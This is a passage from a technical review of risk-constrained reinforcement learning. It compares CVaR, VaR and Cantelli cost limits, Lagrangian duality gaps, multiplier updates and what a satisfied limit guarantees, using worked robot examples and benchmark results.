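The main argument for Canary is that its constraint is easier to estimate at strict tail levels. Tangri and Calliess measure this by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a fixed policy and a batch of N episodes, they show that the relative variance is proportional to:

- 1/(pN) for the breach indicator, where p is the probability that an episode exceeds d;
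- 1/(εN) for CVaR, where ε is the tail level;
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli limit, where f is the probability that an episode has any cost at all.

The denominators are the expected numbers of informative episodes. In a batch of 1,000 episodes with p = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and f = 0.9, they are 10, 20 and 900. As ε approaches zero, the first two estimates become useless, while the third is unaffected. Tangri and Calliess observed this pattern in a small grid task with 30 seeds. The advantage over CVaR disappears if costs are so rare that f is no larger than ε.

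The result also assumes that a few episodes do not dominate the average squared cost. In the example with three disasters, every episode has some cost, so f = 1, but the disasters account for 97 per cent of the average squared cost. The relative variance of that average is about 30/N, only slightly below the 32/N for the breach indicator at d = 25. The Cantelli estimate is therefore much more stable than the breach indicator when costs are frequent and moderate, as with energy use, but not when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

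### Canary's results at a tail level of 0.02

Tangri and Calliess tested the algorithms on three tasks, using 30 seeds for each, and did not discount cost. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery (d = 150). In PointGoal, a robot reaches targets among hazards (d = 100). In IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid with icy tiles (d = 5.5). Tangri and Calliess call a seed safe if its average breach rate over the second half of training is at most 2 per cent. The indicator and CVaR methods in the table both extend CPO.

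| Task | Method | Breach rate | Safe seeds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | Indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | No limit (PPO) | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | Indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | No limit (PPO) | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
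| | Indicator | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | No limit (PPO) | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest breach rate in every task, and that rate also fluctuated least. But the indicator method, which scored zero on EcoAnt, failed only narrowly. It breached in 3 per cent of episodes instead of 2, and earned two and a half times Canary's return. On PointGoal, the CVaR method was safe as often as Canary and had a higher average return, but returns varied too much between seeds to say which is better.

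Canary was safe on EcoAnt and PointGoal even though every seed in both tasks finished without meeting the Cantelli limit. At ε = 0.02, meeting it requires the cost limit to lie at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, but the typical distances given earlier were only 6.1 and 5.0. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that breach rates are no higher than about 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. The actual rates were much lower because the cost distributions were far from the worst case. Had Canary met its limit, the return would probably have been lower still. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds did meet the limit.

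In a separate test on IcyLake with d = 15 and 500 seeds, breach rates settled at between a quarter and a half of the chosen ε. A designer could compensate by setting ε above the rate they want, but would then rely on experience with the task instead of the inequality.

### Using VaR to train for CVaR

VaR can also be useful when CVaR is the real target. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) maximises the CVaR of the return, so the bad tail is the low end, and it sets no separate cost limit. The usual policy gradient for this objective uses only the worst ε share of episodes and discards the rest, including the successes. If all the worst episodes have the same return, the gradient is zero.

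VaR, unlike CVaR, has a Bellman equation of its own, so an algorithm can learn it from single steps. Luo and Delage's critic v(s, u) predicts the u-quantile of future return from state s. For a step with reward r to state s′, it draws a random level u′ between 0 and 1 and computes

δ = r + γv(s′, u′) − v(s, u).

In the simplest version, the prediction rises by an amount proportional to u if δ is zero or positive, and falls by an amount proportional to 1 − u if δ is negative. The average change is proportional to u − P(δ < 0), so the prediction stops moving on average when a share u of outcomes lies below it. The actor uses u − P(δ < 0) as the advantage of an action. At u = 0.1, an action that falls short of the prediction 4 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.06, and one that falls short 30 per cent of the time has an advantage of −0.2. Every step of an episode provides some information,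 whether or not the episode ended badly.

The level u changes during an episode. After a large reward, the agent needs less from the remaining steps to reach its original quantile, so u falls. After a small reward, u rises. The final algorithm uses u only to compute the advantage, and its policy depends on the state alone.

Luo and Delage do not recommend optimising a single VaR, because it ignores everything beyond the quantile and may tolerate catastrophes. They maximise

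(1 − ω) CVaR_ε + ω × (average of VaR_u over u from 0 to ε),

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The two parts are equal by the integral formula for CVaR, so the combination has the same optimum as CVaR alone. The difference is in the gradients. The first part learns from the worst episodes and the second from all the data. Reducing ω to zero during training leaves the ordinary CVaR method, with its convergence properties. Whether the VaR part would converge by itself from an arbitrary starting point is an open question.

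The experiments covered three simulated tasks, with ten seeds and 20 episodes per update. In a maze where the shortest path crosses a square with a very noisy reward, the plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the combined method quickly settled on the longer, safer path. In a lunar landing task with a noisy bonus on the right, only the combined method learned to land on the left almost every time. This remedy matters less for WCSAC, because its cost critic already learns from every transition in the replay buffer.

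## Does adjusting a multiplier find the best policy within the limit?

If the limit is on average cost, some fixed multiplier makes the best policy within the limit one of the best policies for the penalised reward, as long as policies may be random and at least one of them is strictly within the limit. There is sometimes no such multiplier for a limit on CVaR, even in a problem with a single decision.

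### The Lagrangian as a game

Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy and K(π) for the measure of its cost that the limit concerns. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(K(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

One player chooses π to maximize L, and the other chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy breaks the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value L can take is R(π). So when the policy player moves first, the best value it can guarantee is P, the highest return within the limit.

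Training reverses the order by setting λ first. The algorithm trains the policy to maximize L at that λ, and searches for the λ at which the best achievable L is lowest. This lowest value is D. Choosing the policy after λ is set can't lower the value, so D ≥ P. Strong duality means D = P. When D is larger, the difference is the duality gap, and training against a multiplier may never produce the best policy within the limit.

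Consider a robot that makes one decision under a cost limit of 1.5.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 |

If the limit applies to the mean cost, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.75 and otherwise waits, which earns 7.5 on average. At λ = 5, waiting and the shortcut both score 7.5 and the detour scores 6.5, so D is also 7.5 and there is no gap. But if the robot is not allowed to randomise, its best option within the limit is the detour, which earns 4. D is still 7.5, so the gap is 3.5.

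### Why the gap closes for average cost

The general argument uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The expected return is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r, so both are linear in the occupancy measure μ. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set because they are defined by linear equations, which require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Any μ in the set comes from the policy that chooses each action in state s in proportion to μ(s, a). With finitely many states and actions, the problem is therefore a linear program, so strong duality holds. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*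 (2026) proves strong duality this way. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses the same convexity for continuous states and actions.

These proofs usually assume Slater's condition, which requires a policy strictly within the limit. Such a policy also keeps the multiplier finite. If its cost is d − ξ and its return is R₀, the right λ is at most (P − R₀)/ξ. In the example, waiting has R₀ = 0 and ξ = 1.5, so λ ≤ 7.5/1.5 = 5.

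Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so some duality gap can remain. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* relates the size of this gap to how well the network approximates arbitrary policies. If policies must be deterministic, the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) still proves a zero gap in its setting, using instead the convexity of the set of values that deterministic policies can achieve.

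### Why CVaR breaks the argument

An occupancy measure doesn't show how costs cluster within episodes. One policy might take one unsafe step in every episode, and another might take ten in a tenth of its episodes and none in the rest. Without discounting, both average one unsafe step per episode, but at ε = 0.1 their CVaRs are 1 and 10.

Randomising between two policies gives a CVaR at least as high as the weighted average of their separate CVaRs. The inequality is reversed in portfolio problems, where losses are added together and CVaR is convex. In the example, taking the shortcut in three quarters of episodes and waiting in the rest has a mean cost of 1.5 but a CVaR of 2 at ε = 0.1, because the worst tenth of episodes are all shortcuts.

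Under a CVaR limit of 1.5, the best policy takes the detour with probability 0.95 and the shortcut with probability 0.05. Its CVaR is 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5, and it earns 4.3. An exact optimiser doesn't choose this policy at any multiplier λ. Waiting scores 1.5λ, the detour 4 + 0.5λ and the shortcut 10 − 0.5λ, and a mixture never scores more than the best of the three. When λ is below 5, the shortcut scores highest, but its CVaR is over the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 5, waiting scores highest and λ falls. D is again 7.5, which is 3.2 more than the best policy earns, even though the robot may randomise and waiting is strictly within the limit.

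WCSAC would not get stuck in this way, but only because it enforces a weaker limit. Its losses average Γ(s, a) over the policy's actions, and in this example Γ is the cost of each action. The algorithm would therefore settle near the mixture of shortcut and waiting, helped by the entropy bonus, which makes the policy change smoothly with λ. The average Γ would be 1.5, but the true CVaR would be 2. Yang and colleagues do not prove that WCSAC converges, and a strong duality argument for average cost would not prove convergence for the CVaR of the whole episode.

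### Turning CVaR into an average

The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev from the first section offers a way round part of the problem:

CVaR_ε(C) = min over η of {η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε}.

It follows that a policy satisfies CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d exactly when some number η satisfies

η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε ≤ d.

If the CVaR is within the limit, setting η to the VaR satisfies the inequality. Conversely, if some η satisfies the inequality, the CVaR is within the limit, because every η gives an upper bound on the CVaR. For a fixed η, the constraint is a limit on an average, but the designer must also choose η.

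The quantity averaged is the episode's excess cost over η, which is not a sum of per-step costs. Chow and colleagues solve this by adding a running budget to the state. The budget starts at η, and each step subtracts its cost and divides the remainder by the discount factor γ. If the budget is negative when the episode ends, the agent receives a penalty of λ/ε times the shortfall. For example, without discounting, a budget of 3 and five unsafe steps that cost 1 each leave a shortfall of 2, so at ε = 0.1 the penalty is 20λ. On this larger state, the ordinary Bellman equation applies for given η and λ, and so does the occupancy argument.

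In the robot's decision, η = 1 turns the limit into 1 + 10q ≤ 1.5, where q is the probability of the shortcut. The right multiplier, 0.6, then gives the true optimum of 4.3. A poor choice of η lowers the best policy's reward, to about 4.2 at η = 1.2 and to 2.4 at η = 0.9. Choosing η and the policy together is still hard because the limit is not jointly convex in the two.

### What Chow and colleagues proved

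Chow and colleagues update all three variables at once. Their simplest algorithm runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and then takes three steps:

- η rises if more than a share ε of the episodes cost at least η, and falls if fewer do, so it tracks VaR.
- The policy moves to lower its expected objective cost plus λ/ε times the average excess over η.
- λ rises if η plus the average excess divided by ε is above the limit, and falls otherwise.

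They prove that the policy converges, with probability 1, to a locally optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that episode length is bounded, that the policy varies smoothly with its weights, and that some policy is strictly within the limit. The step sizes must shrink at prescribed rates, with η changing fastest and λ slowest, so that the slower variables are nearly constant while each faster one adjusts. The algorithm also keeps every variable within a bounded range, and doubles the upper bound on λ if λ converges to it.

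Chow and colleagues prove similar results for versions that learn a critic and update after each step. In their proof, the critic is linear in fixed features and has to learn faster than everything else. WCSAC uses neural networks, and Yang and colleagues advise a higher learning rate for the multiplier λ than for the networks, which reverses the order in the proof.

The theorem's guarantee is only local. It concerns a point where no small change to the policy or to η improves the Lagrangian and no change in λ lowers it. The best policy in the robot's decision is such a point, with λ = 0.6. It scores 4.3, while always taking the shortcut scores 9.7 at the same λ. An optimiser that searches all policies would choose the shortcut, but one that takes small steps can stay at the best policy. A local guarantee can therefore hold despite a duality gap, but it does not bound how far the local solution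 is from the best one.

### Choosing η before the multiplier

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, criticise earlier relaxations, including that of Chow and colleagues, for having no proven exact relation to the original problem. An optimized certainty equivalent is a risk measure, such as CVaR, that has the same form as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula but allows other functions in place of the excess divided by ε.

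Their relaxation is partial because it applies duality to the policy and the multiplier λ but not to η. For a fixed η, the limit is on an average, so strong duality holds under Slater's condition. An outer loop then searches for the best η. The result is exact if Slater's condition holds for every η in some interval around the best one. With a neural network, the loss is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ.

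The robot's decision meets their condition, since waiting is strictly within the limit for every η from 0 up to 1.5, and the partial relaxation gives the correct 4.3. Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality, with η included in the exchange, holds unconditionally. It does not, because their version of the problem has the same gap when the robot faces this decision at every step in a single state.

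Their limit applies to the distribution of costs over individual steps, weighted by how often the policy visits them, whereas WCSAC's applies to the total cost of an episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, each safe step has a cost of 0, and a share p of steps is unsafe, the CVaR is p/ε, up to a maximum of 1. A limit d below 1 therefore only caps the average share of unsafe steps, at εd. It doesn't distinguish one disastrous episode in a hundred from the same total harm spread evenly over all hundred. For a continuous quantity such as speed, the limit does constrain the tail, because it caps the average speed over the fastest fraction ε of steps.

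The convergence proof also assumes a nearly optimal policy for every new pair of η and λ, and it guarantees only an approximately stationary η. With noisy gradients, the bound on the number of updates grows as the inverse eighth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance can multiply the bound by 256. In the experiments, PPO trained the policy for 5 to 18 million steps. The final policies had zero cost in the last ten episodes of all four navigation tasks, and in the speed-limit tasks η settled at the matching upper quantile of the robot's speed. Lee and colleagues had to tune the step sizes of η and λ to get these results.

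### A gap for peak cost

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a duality gap can also arise when the limit applies to the largest cost of any single step. In their example, the agent can act in only one state. Stopping ends the episode with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. Continuing gives a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, and returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on the expected peak cost is 0.4.

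If the policy stops with probability p at each step, the expected peak is (1 − p)/2, because the peak is 0.5 whenever the agent continues at least once. The limit therefore requires p ≥ 0.2. The expected return is

(8 − 4p)/(0.1 + 0.9p),

which is about 25.7 at p = 0.2. This function is convex in p, so for any multiplier the best reply is either never to stop or to stop at once. Never stopping scores 80 − 0.1λ and stopping at once scores 4 + 0.4λ. They are equal at λ = 152, where both score 64.8. (The published derivation has a sign error and gives −152, but its final values are correct.)

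The proof considers only policies that use the same p at every step. An agent with memory could decide at random at the start, continuing for ever with probability 0.8 and stopping immediately otherwise. Its expected peak would be 0.4 and its return 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8, which closes the gap. So this gap comes from the lack of memory, whereas the CVaR gap in the robot's decision remains under any randomisation.

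Mukhopadhyay and colleagues respond by dropping the multiplier. Their algorithm improves either the reward or the peak cost at each update, depending on which of two scaled quantities is larger. The best policy under this substitute objective exceeds the limit by at most a tolerance that the designer sets through the scaling.

### Overshoot and PID control

A zero gap guarantees that a correct multiplier exists, but the updates may still keep moving λ above and below it. Suppose cost falls at a rate proportional to how far λ is above its correct value, and λ rises at a rate proportional to how far cost is above d. When cost has fallen to d, λ is at its peak, so cost continues to fall below d. If both rates are 0.01 per update, one full cycle takes about 630 updates, and in this simple model the oscillation continues indefinitely.

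PID control, a standard method in engineering, sets λ from three terms. The integral term accumulates past violations, as the plain update does. The proportional term depends on the current violation and is zero when the violation is zero. The derivative term depends on how fast the violation is changing. In the model above, adding a proportional term of twice the current violation is just enough to stop the oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel brought the method to constrained reinforcement learning in 2020.

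PID control had uneven benefits in the experiments of Keswani and colleagues, who used it in two baselines with a limit of 25 on mean cost. Plain SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on average in four of ten tasks, and its PID version did so in three. For TD3, another off-policy algorithm, adding PID control raised the number of tasks over the limit from two to five. The settings of the three terms matter, so these results do not show that PID control is harmful, only that adding it does not guarantee that a policy will meet the limit.

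Another remedy changes the Lagrangian itself. Designers use the final policy from training, not an average over all iterations, so *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) and Montenegro and colleagues study whether the last iterate converges. Montenegro and colleagues subtract ωλ²/2 from the Lagrangian, where ω is a small constant. For a given policy, the best multiplier is then the violation divided by ω, or zero if there is no violation. This stops λ from jumping between extremes but introduces a bias. For example, if λ must be 5 to hold the limit and ω = 0.01, the policy settles 0.05 above the limit.

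They prove convergence to a global optimum for continuous states and actions, given suitable exact or noisy gradients. The proof assumes that a saddle point exists, which implies strong duality, and that the gradient is always large enough when the policy is far from optimal. Their algorithms can also be used with CVaR limits, but the robot's decision has no global saddle point under such a limit.

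### Which signal should move the multiplier?

WCSAC updates λ from the cost critic's Γ, whereas Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic uses real episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (CVaR_ε of recent episode costs − d)).

If the limit is 15, the true CVaR is 20, and the critic estimates it at 12, WCSAC lowers λ even though the policy is unsafe, and keeps lowering it until the critic improves. Keswani and colleagues criticise WCSAC for this, especially early in training. In this example, their own update raises λ. If the critic's estimates are all 40 per cent too low, making λ about 1.67 times as large restores the correct penalty.

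The real signal cannot correct every error, because the actor still learns from the critic which actions to avoid. If the critic misses a hazard completely, no value of λ makes the policy avoid it. λ keeps rising as the costs continue, but the growing penalty falls only on the hazards the critic recognises. The policy could become very cautious around those hazards and still not avoid the one the critic misses.

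When the critic overestimates CVaR, WCSAC can earn less reward than the limit allows. If the true CVaR is 12, the estimate is 20 and the limit lies between them, λ rises even though the policy is already safe. Updating λ from real episodes lets it fall until the policy's CVaR reaches the limit. This update also compares undiscounted costs with the undiscounted limit, so it needs no formula to convert between discounted and undiscounted values.

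However, real episodes provide a slow and noisy signal. At ε = 0.1, the CVaR for a window of 50 episodes is based on only five of them, and some come from older policies. The algorithm updates λ after every environment step, but the window changes only when an episode ends. With episodes of 1,000 steps, one disaster would influence 50,000 updates before it left the window, even if the policy had long since changed. Keswani and colleagues report lower average costs than WCSAC in six of ten tasks, the same cost in one and higher costs in three. Their algorithm also trains its reward critics differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using real episodes.

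### Trust regions instead of a multiplier

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next, so a violation early in training does not leave a large λ behind. Like Canary, it maximises estimated return within a trust region, here with a limit on estimated CVaR. If no policy in the region meets that limit, the update only reduces CVaR. The method does not need strong duality, but its small steps can still lead to a policy that is only locally optimal.

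Predicting a new policy's CVaR is difficult because the data in the replay buffer came from older policies. The algorithm predicts the mean and mean square of the cost return, weighting each recorded action by how much more likely the new policy is to take it than the older policy was, and then applies the Gaussian formula for CVaR. It also shrinks the permitted step as the current policy diverges from the older ones. The permitted step is 38 per cent of the basic step limit when the KL divergence between them equals that limit, and about 8 per cent when the divergence is ten times the limit.

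If costs are Gaussian, a theorem bounds how far the true CVaR can exceed the prediction. But the practical algorithm drops the error terms from the constraint because they would make the steps too small, so the bound no longer guarantees that an update is safe.

In tests with five seeds, the trust-region method scored higher than WCSAC in every task that both were tested on. The score was the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations. Agents trained with WCSAC stopped moving in two tasks, which the paper attributes to the instability of the Lagrangian method. That explanation is plausible, but the two algorithms also differ in how they update the policy. The trust-region method scored about as well when it limited the mean instead of CVaR, which suggests that much of its advantage came from the update rather than the risk measure, though the CVaR version had fewer violations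 in three of the tasks.

### State augmentation and reward penalties

The reward penalty that Jiang and colleagues use for a VaR limit also has a version for a CVaR-like limit, in which an episode that exceeds d loses λ times the excess. They prove that the best policy under this penalty is also the best policy subject to

E[max(0, C − d)] ≤ β,

for some β that depends on λ. It is at most the difference between the best return without a limit and the best return with no breaches, divided by λ.

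Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR limit, but it is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with η fixed at d, so it guarantees only that CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d + β/ε. With the returns of 30 and 10 from the earlier example, λ = 8 gives β ≤ 2.5. At d = 25 and ε = 0.1, the bound on CVaR is then 50, and lowering it to 30 requires λ = 40. To keep CVaR at or below 25, a designer could instead penalise the excess over 20 and aim for β = 0.5.

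The theorem takes λ as given, so it does not show which λ produces a desired β, and for some values of β there may be no λ that works reliably. In the robot's decision, penalising the excess over 1 makes the shortcut best when λ is below 6 and the detour best when λ is above 6. The best mixture, with β = 0.05, is optimal only when λ is exactly 6, where it ties with both actions.

Jiang and colleagues' version of soft actor-critic starts with a λ set by hand and reduces it by 5 per cent whenever the highest-cost episode in a recent batch is within the limit, down to a fixed minimum. It never raises λ, so it cannot correct a starting value that is too low. As a second safeguard, the algorithm selects only actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost is within d.

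It did marginally better than WCSAC on both expected reward and expected cost over five runs of a simulated task of merging into motorway traffic. Jiang and colleagues concede that the starting value and minimum of λ may need tuning for each environment, which brings back some of the hand-weighting that constrained methods are meant to avoid.

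## What does a satisfied limit guarantee?

If a policy's CVaR is at most d, the share of its episodes that cost more than d is below ε, a slightly stronger result than the "at most ε" shown in the first section. If the share were ε or more, the worst ε share of episodes would all cost more than d, so the CVaR would also be above d. This holds for any cost distribution, including those where costs are whole numbers.

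When costs cannot be negative, a CVaR limit of d also restricts how often very large costs occur. Let p be the probability that an episode costs more than some amount x above d. These episodes all belong to the worst ε share and add more than px/ε to its average cost. That average is at most d, so p must be below εd/x. With d = 25 and ε = 0.1, fewer than 1 per cent of episodes can cost more than 250, whereas a VaR limit with the same values would allow up to 10 per cent.

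These guarantees weaken as ε grows. Keswani and colleagues used ε = 0.5 in their main experiments, and Yang and colleagues used 0.5 and 1 in their two hardest navigation tasks. At ε = 0.5, meeting a limit of 25 guarantees only that fewer than half of episodes have a cost above 25 and fewer than one in twenty have a cost above 250.

A satisfied limit does not cap the cost of any single episode. If each of 1,000 steps can incur a cost of 1, the next episode can still incur a total cost of 1,000. Even a policy with a 1 per cent chance of breaching the limit in each episode has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach in 100 independent episodes.

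The probability also averages over starting positions. Suppose 5 per cent of them always lead to a cost of 40 and the rest to a cost of 5. At ε = 0.1 the CVaR is 22.5, which is within a limit of 25. But if the robot starts from one of the bad positions, that episode is certain to breach the limit.

### Errors in the estimated CVaR

Training works with an estimate of CVaR, so the error in that estimate weakens the guarantee. Keswani and colleagues bound this error using the quantile critic's average accuracy. Let e(τ) be the true quantile minus the predicted one at level τ, and let δ² be the average of e(τ)² over all levels from 0 to 1. Then

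|true CVaR_ε − estimated CVaR_ε| ≤ δ/√ε.

CVaR is the average quantile over the top ε of levels, so its error is the average of e(τ) over the same levels:

|(1/ε) ∫ e(τ) dτ| ≤ (1/ε) × √ε × √(∫ e(τ)² dτ) ≤ δ/√ε, with both integrals from 1 − ε to 1.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to e(τ) and the constant 1. The second holds because the integral of e(τ)² over the tail is at most its integral over all levels, which is δ².

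With δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the error can be as large as 2/√0.05, or about 8.9. A policy with an estimated CVaR of 25 could therefore have a true CVaR as high as 33.9. To guarantee a true CVaR of at most 25, training would have to use a limit of 16.1.

The largest error occurs when the critic is exact except in the top 5 per cent of levels, where every prediction is 8.9 too low. If the predictions at all levels were 2 too low, δ would be the same but the CVaR error would be only 2. The first case is a realistic concern, because very high-cost episodes are the rarest in the critic's training data.

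A limit on the estimated mean gives a much weaker guarantee. With the same critic error, a limit of 25 ensures only that the true mean is at most 27. If costs cannot be negative, the worst 5 per cent of episodes could account for all of that mean, so the CVaR could be as high as 27/0.05 = 540.

The bound is hard to apply because δ is unknown. Computing it requires the true quantiles, which the critic is trained to estimate. Keswani and colleagues therefore train with the original limit instead of the tightened one. They argue that the bound describes a worst case and that the critic's training loss, their proxy for δ, quickly becomes small.

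A low training loss is weak evidence, however, because the targets contain the critic's own predictions. If the replay buffer contains no visits to a rare hazard, a critic that predicts zero cost everywhere has a loss of zero, no matter how costly the hazard is. Small errors can also accumulate from step to step. For a fixed policy, each exact Bellman update multiplies the distance between the predicted and true distributions by at most γ. If one update would change the predictions by at most b at any state and action, then δ is at most b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a discrepancy of only 0.02 per update allows δ to be as large as 2.

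The problem is worse for WCSAC because its training limit is in discounted units. An undiscounted limit of 25 becomes about 2.5, so at ε = 0.05 the tightened limit is positive only if δ is below 0.56.

The theorem fits WCSAC better than it fits Keswani and colleagues' own algorithm. The theorem assumes that the critic's estimate is within the limit, but their algorithm adjusts its multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes. That estimate does not depend on δ, but it has sampling error.

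A designer can also avoid δ by testing the final policy. If the true breach probability were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no breach in 299 independent episodes would be just under 5 per cent. A test with no breaches in 299 such episodes therefore supports a breach probability below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the policy and the environment stay the same.

### A tighter bound for Pareto tails

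Keswani and colleagues also prove a tighter bound on the breach probability for costs whose excesses over VaR follow a generalised Pareto distribution. In the notation used earlier, it has a scale b and a shape ξ, here at least 0 and below 1. (They write ν for the shape.) The average excess is b/(1 − ξ), so

CVaR = VaR + b/(1 − ξ).

If CVaR is at most d, then d must be at least b/(1 − ξ) above VaR. Inserting this distance into the formula for the tail gives

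P(C > d) ≤ ε(1 + ξ/(1 − ξ))^(−1/ξ) = ε(1 − ξ)^(1/ξ).

The factor multiplying ε approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as ξ approaches zero (an exponential tail), and is 0.25 at ξ = 0.5 (a heavier tail). For ε = 0.05, the breach probability is therefore at most about 1.8 per cent with the exponential tail and 1.25 per cent with the heavier one.

The published theorem has 1 − ε where this formula has ε, because the definition of ε changes between the main text and the appendix that contains the proof. In the main text ε is the share of outcomes above VaR, while in the appendix it is the share below. The two versions agree at ε = 0.5, the level used in the main experiments. At ε = 0.05, the published theorem with the main text's definition gives a bound of 35 per cent, which is weaker than the 5 per cent that holds without any assumption about the tail. At ε = 0.9 it gives 3.7 per cent, but the correct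 bound is 33 per cent.

A heavier tail gives a lower breach probability because the CVaR is fixed, so rarer breaches can be larger. When CVaR equals d, the average breach exceeds d by (d − VaR)/(1 − ξ). For the same VaR, this excess is twice as large at ξ = 0.5 as at ξ = 0.

The general bound of ε is safer to rely on, because any improvement over it depends entirely on the assumed tail. In the two-step task from the first section, the best policy under the CVaR limit had a breach probability of 0.095 at ε = 0.1, because costs could take only two values. Benchmarks that count unsafe steps also have whole-number costs with a fixed maximum, so a Pareto tail can only approximate their cost distribution.

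### Which cost does the limit cover?

All of these results apply to whichever cost the CVaR describes. A designer usually cares about the total undiscounted cost of an episode, which is the cost that Keswani and colleagues' multiplier is based on. WCSAC's Γ instead describes the discounted cost still to come from a given state.

Discounting gives late costs almost no weight when the total is measured from the start of an episode. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 15 at step 900 adds 15 × 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.002, to that total.

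WCSAC reduces this problem by applying the limit to states from the replay buffer. The cost counts as 13.6 ten steps before it occurs. Its average over all 1,000 steps of the episode is 1.5, which equals the discounted limit for an undiscounted limit of 15. But averaging over steps undercounts early costs instead, because few states come before them. The table shows this for 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, with a discounted limit of about 2.5.

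| When the unsafe steps occur | Discounted cost from the start | Discounted future cost, averaged over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Spread evenly | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.5 |

Yang and colleagues' definition of a safe policy, with Γ within the limit at every visited state and action, does imply something about undiscounted cost. If Gₜ is the discounted cost from step t onwards, every episode satisfies

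total cost = (1 − γ) Σₜ Gₜ + γG₀.

A cost at step k appears in G₀ to Gₖ, with discount weights that add up to (1 − γᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − γ). The sum in the formula therefore counts it with weight 1 − γᵏ⁺¹, and the last term adds the missing γᵏ⁺¹. Under the definition, the expected value of every Gₜ is at most 2.5, because CVaR is never below the mean. The expected total cost of 1,000 steps is then at most 0.01 × 1,000 × 2.5 + 0.99 × 2.5, or about 27.5. This is close to the intended 25, but it bounds only the mean.

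Training limits only the average of Γ, which can miss a large tail risk. Suppose a tenth of starting positions lead to 100 unsafe steps, spread evenly over the episode, and the rest lead to none. At ε = 0.1, the CVaR of the episode's cost is 100. If the agent's observations show which kind of episode it is in, Γ is about 10 throughout the bad episodes and 0 in the others. The average of Γ is then about 1, well below its limit of 2.5, so the multiplier falls even though the CVaR is four times the limit on the episode's cost. The risk in this example comes from which states the agent visits, and averaging Γ over states replaces the tail across episodes with a mean.

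Some methods, such as Lee and colleagues' per-step limit, apply CVaR to the cost of a single step. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of one step's cost once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour, and test their method on machine replacement and energy storage. They note that this measure does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters, which is also true of Lee and colleagues' limit. The measure suits an operator who cares about how severe the costly periods are, but it does not bound the cost of an episode.

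### Static and nested risk

The CVaR of a whole episode can exceed the limit even if the CVaR is within the limit at every state that follows the first step. Suppose the first step has zero cost and leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and there is no discounting. From A, the future cost is 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. From B, it is always 5. At ε = 0.1, the CVaR is 5 from either state. But the worst tenth of all episodes consists of the 2.5 per cent with a cost of 10 and another 7.5 per cent with a cost of 5, so the CVaR of the whole episode is 6.25.

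Breach probabilities do not have this problem, because the overall probability of a breach is the average of the probabilities from A and B. If neither exceeds ε, the average doesn't either.

The ranking of two plans by CVaR can also reverse after the first step. A plan that costs 5.5 from either state has a lower CVaR at the start than the plan above (5.5 instead of 6.25), but a higher CVaR from both states after the first step (5.5 instead of 5). An agent that minimised CVaR afresh at each step would choose the new plan and then abandon it, whichever state it reached.

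A risk measure that rules out such reversals is time-consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the formal condition: if two plans have the same immediate cost, and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step on, then the first must be no riskier now. Under some basic conditions, a time-consistent measure must be recursive, or nested, meaning that it assesses the risk at each step by combining the immediate cost with the risk already computed for the next state. The CVaR limit here instead uses a static measure, which is applied once to the total cost.

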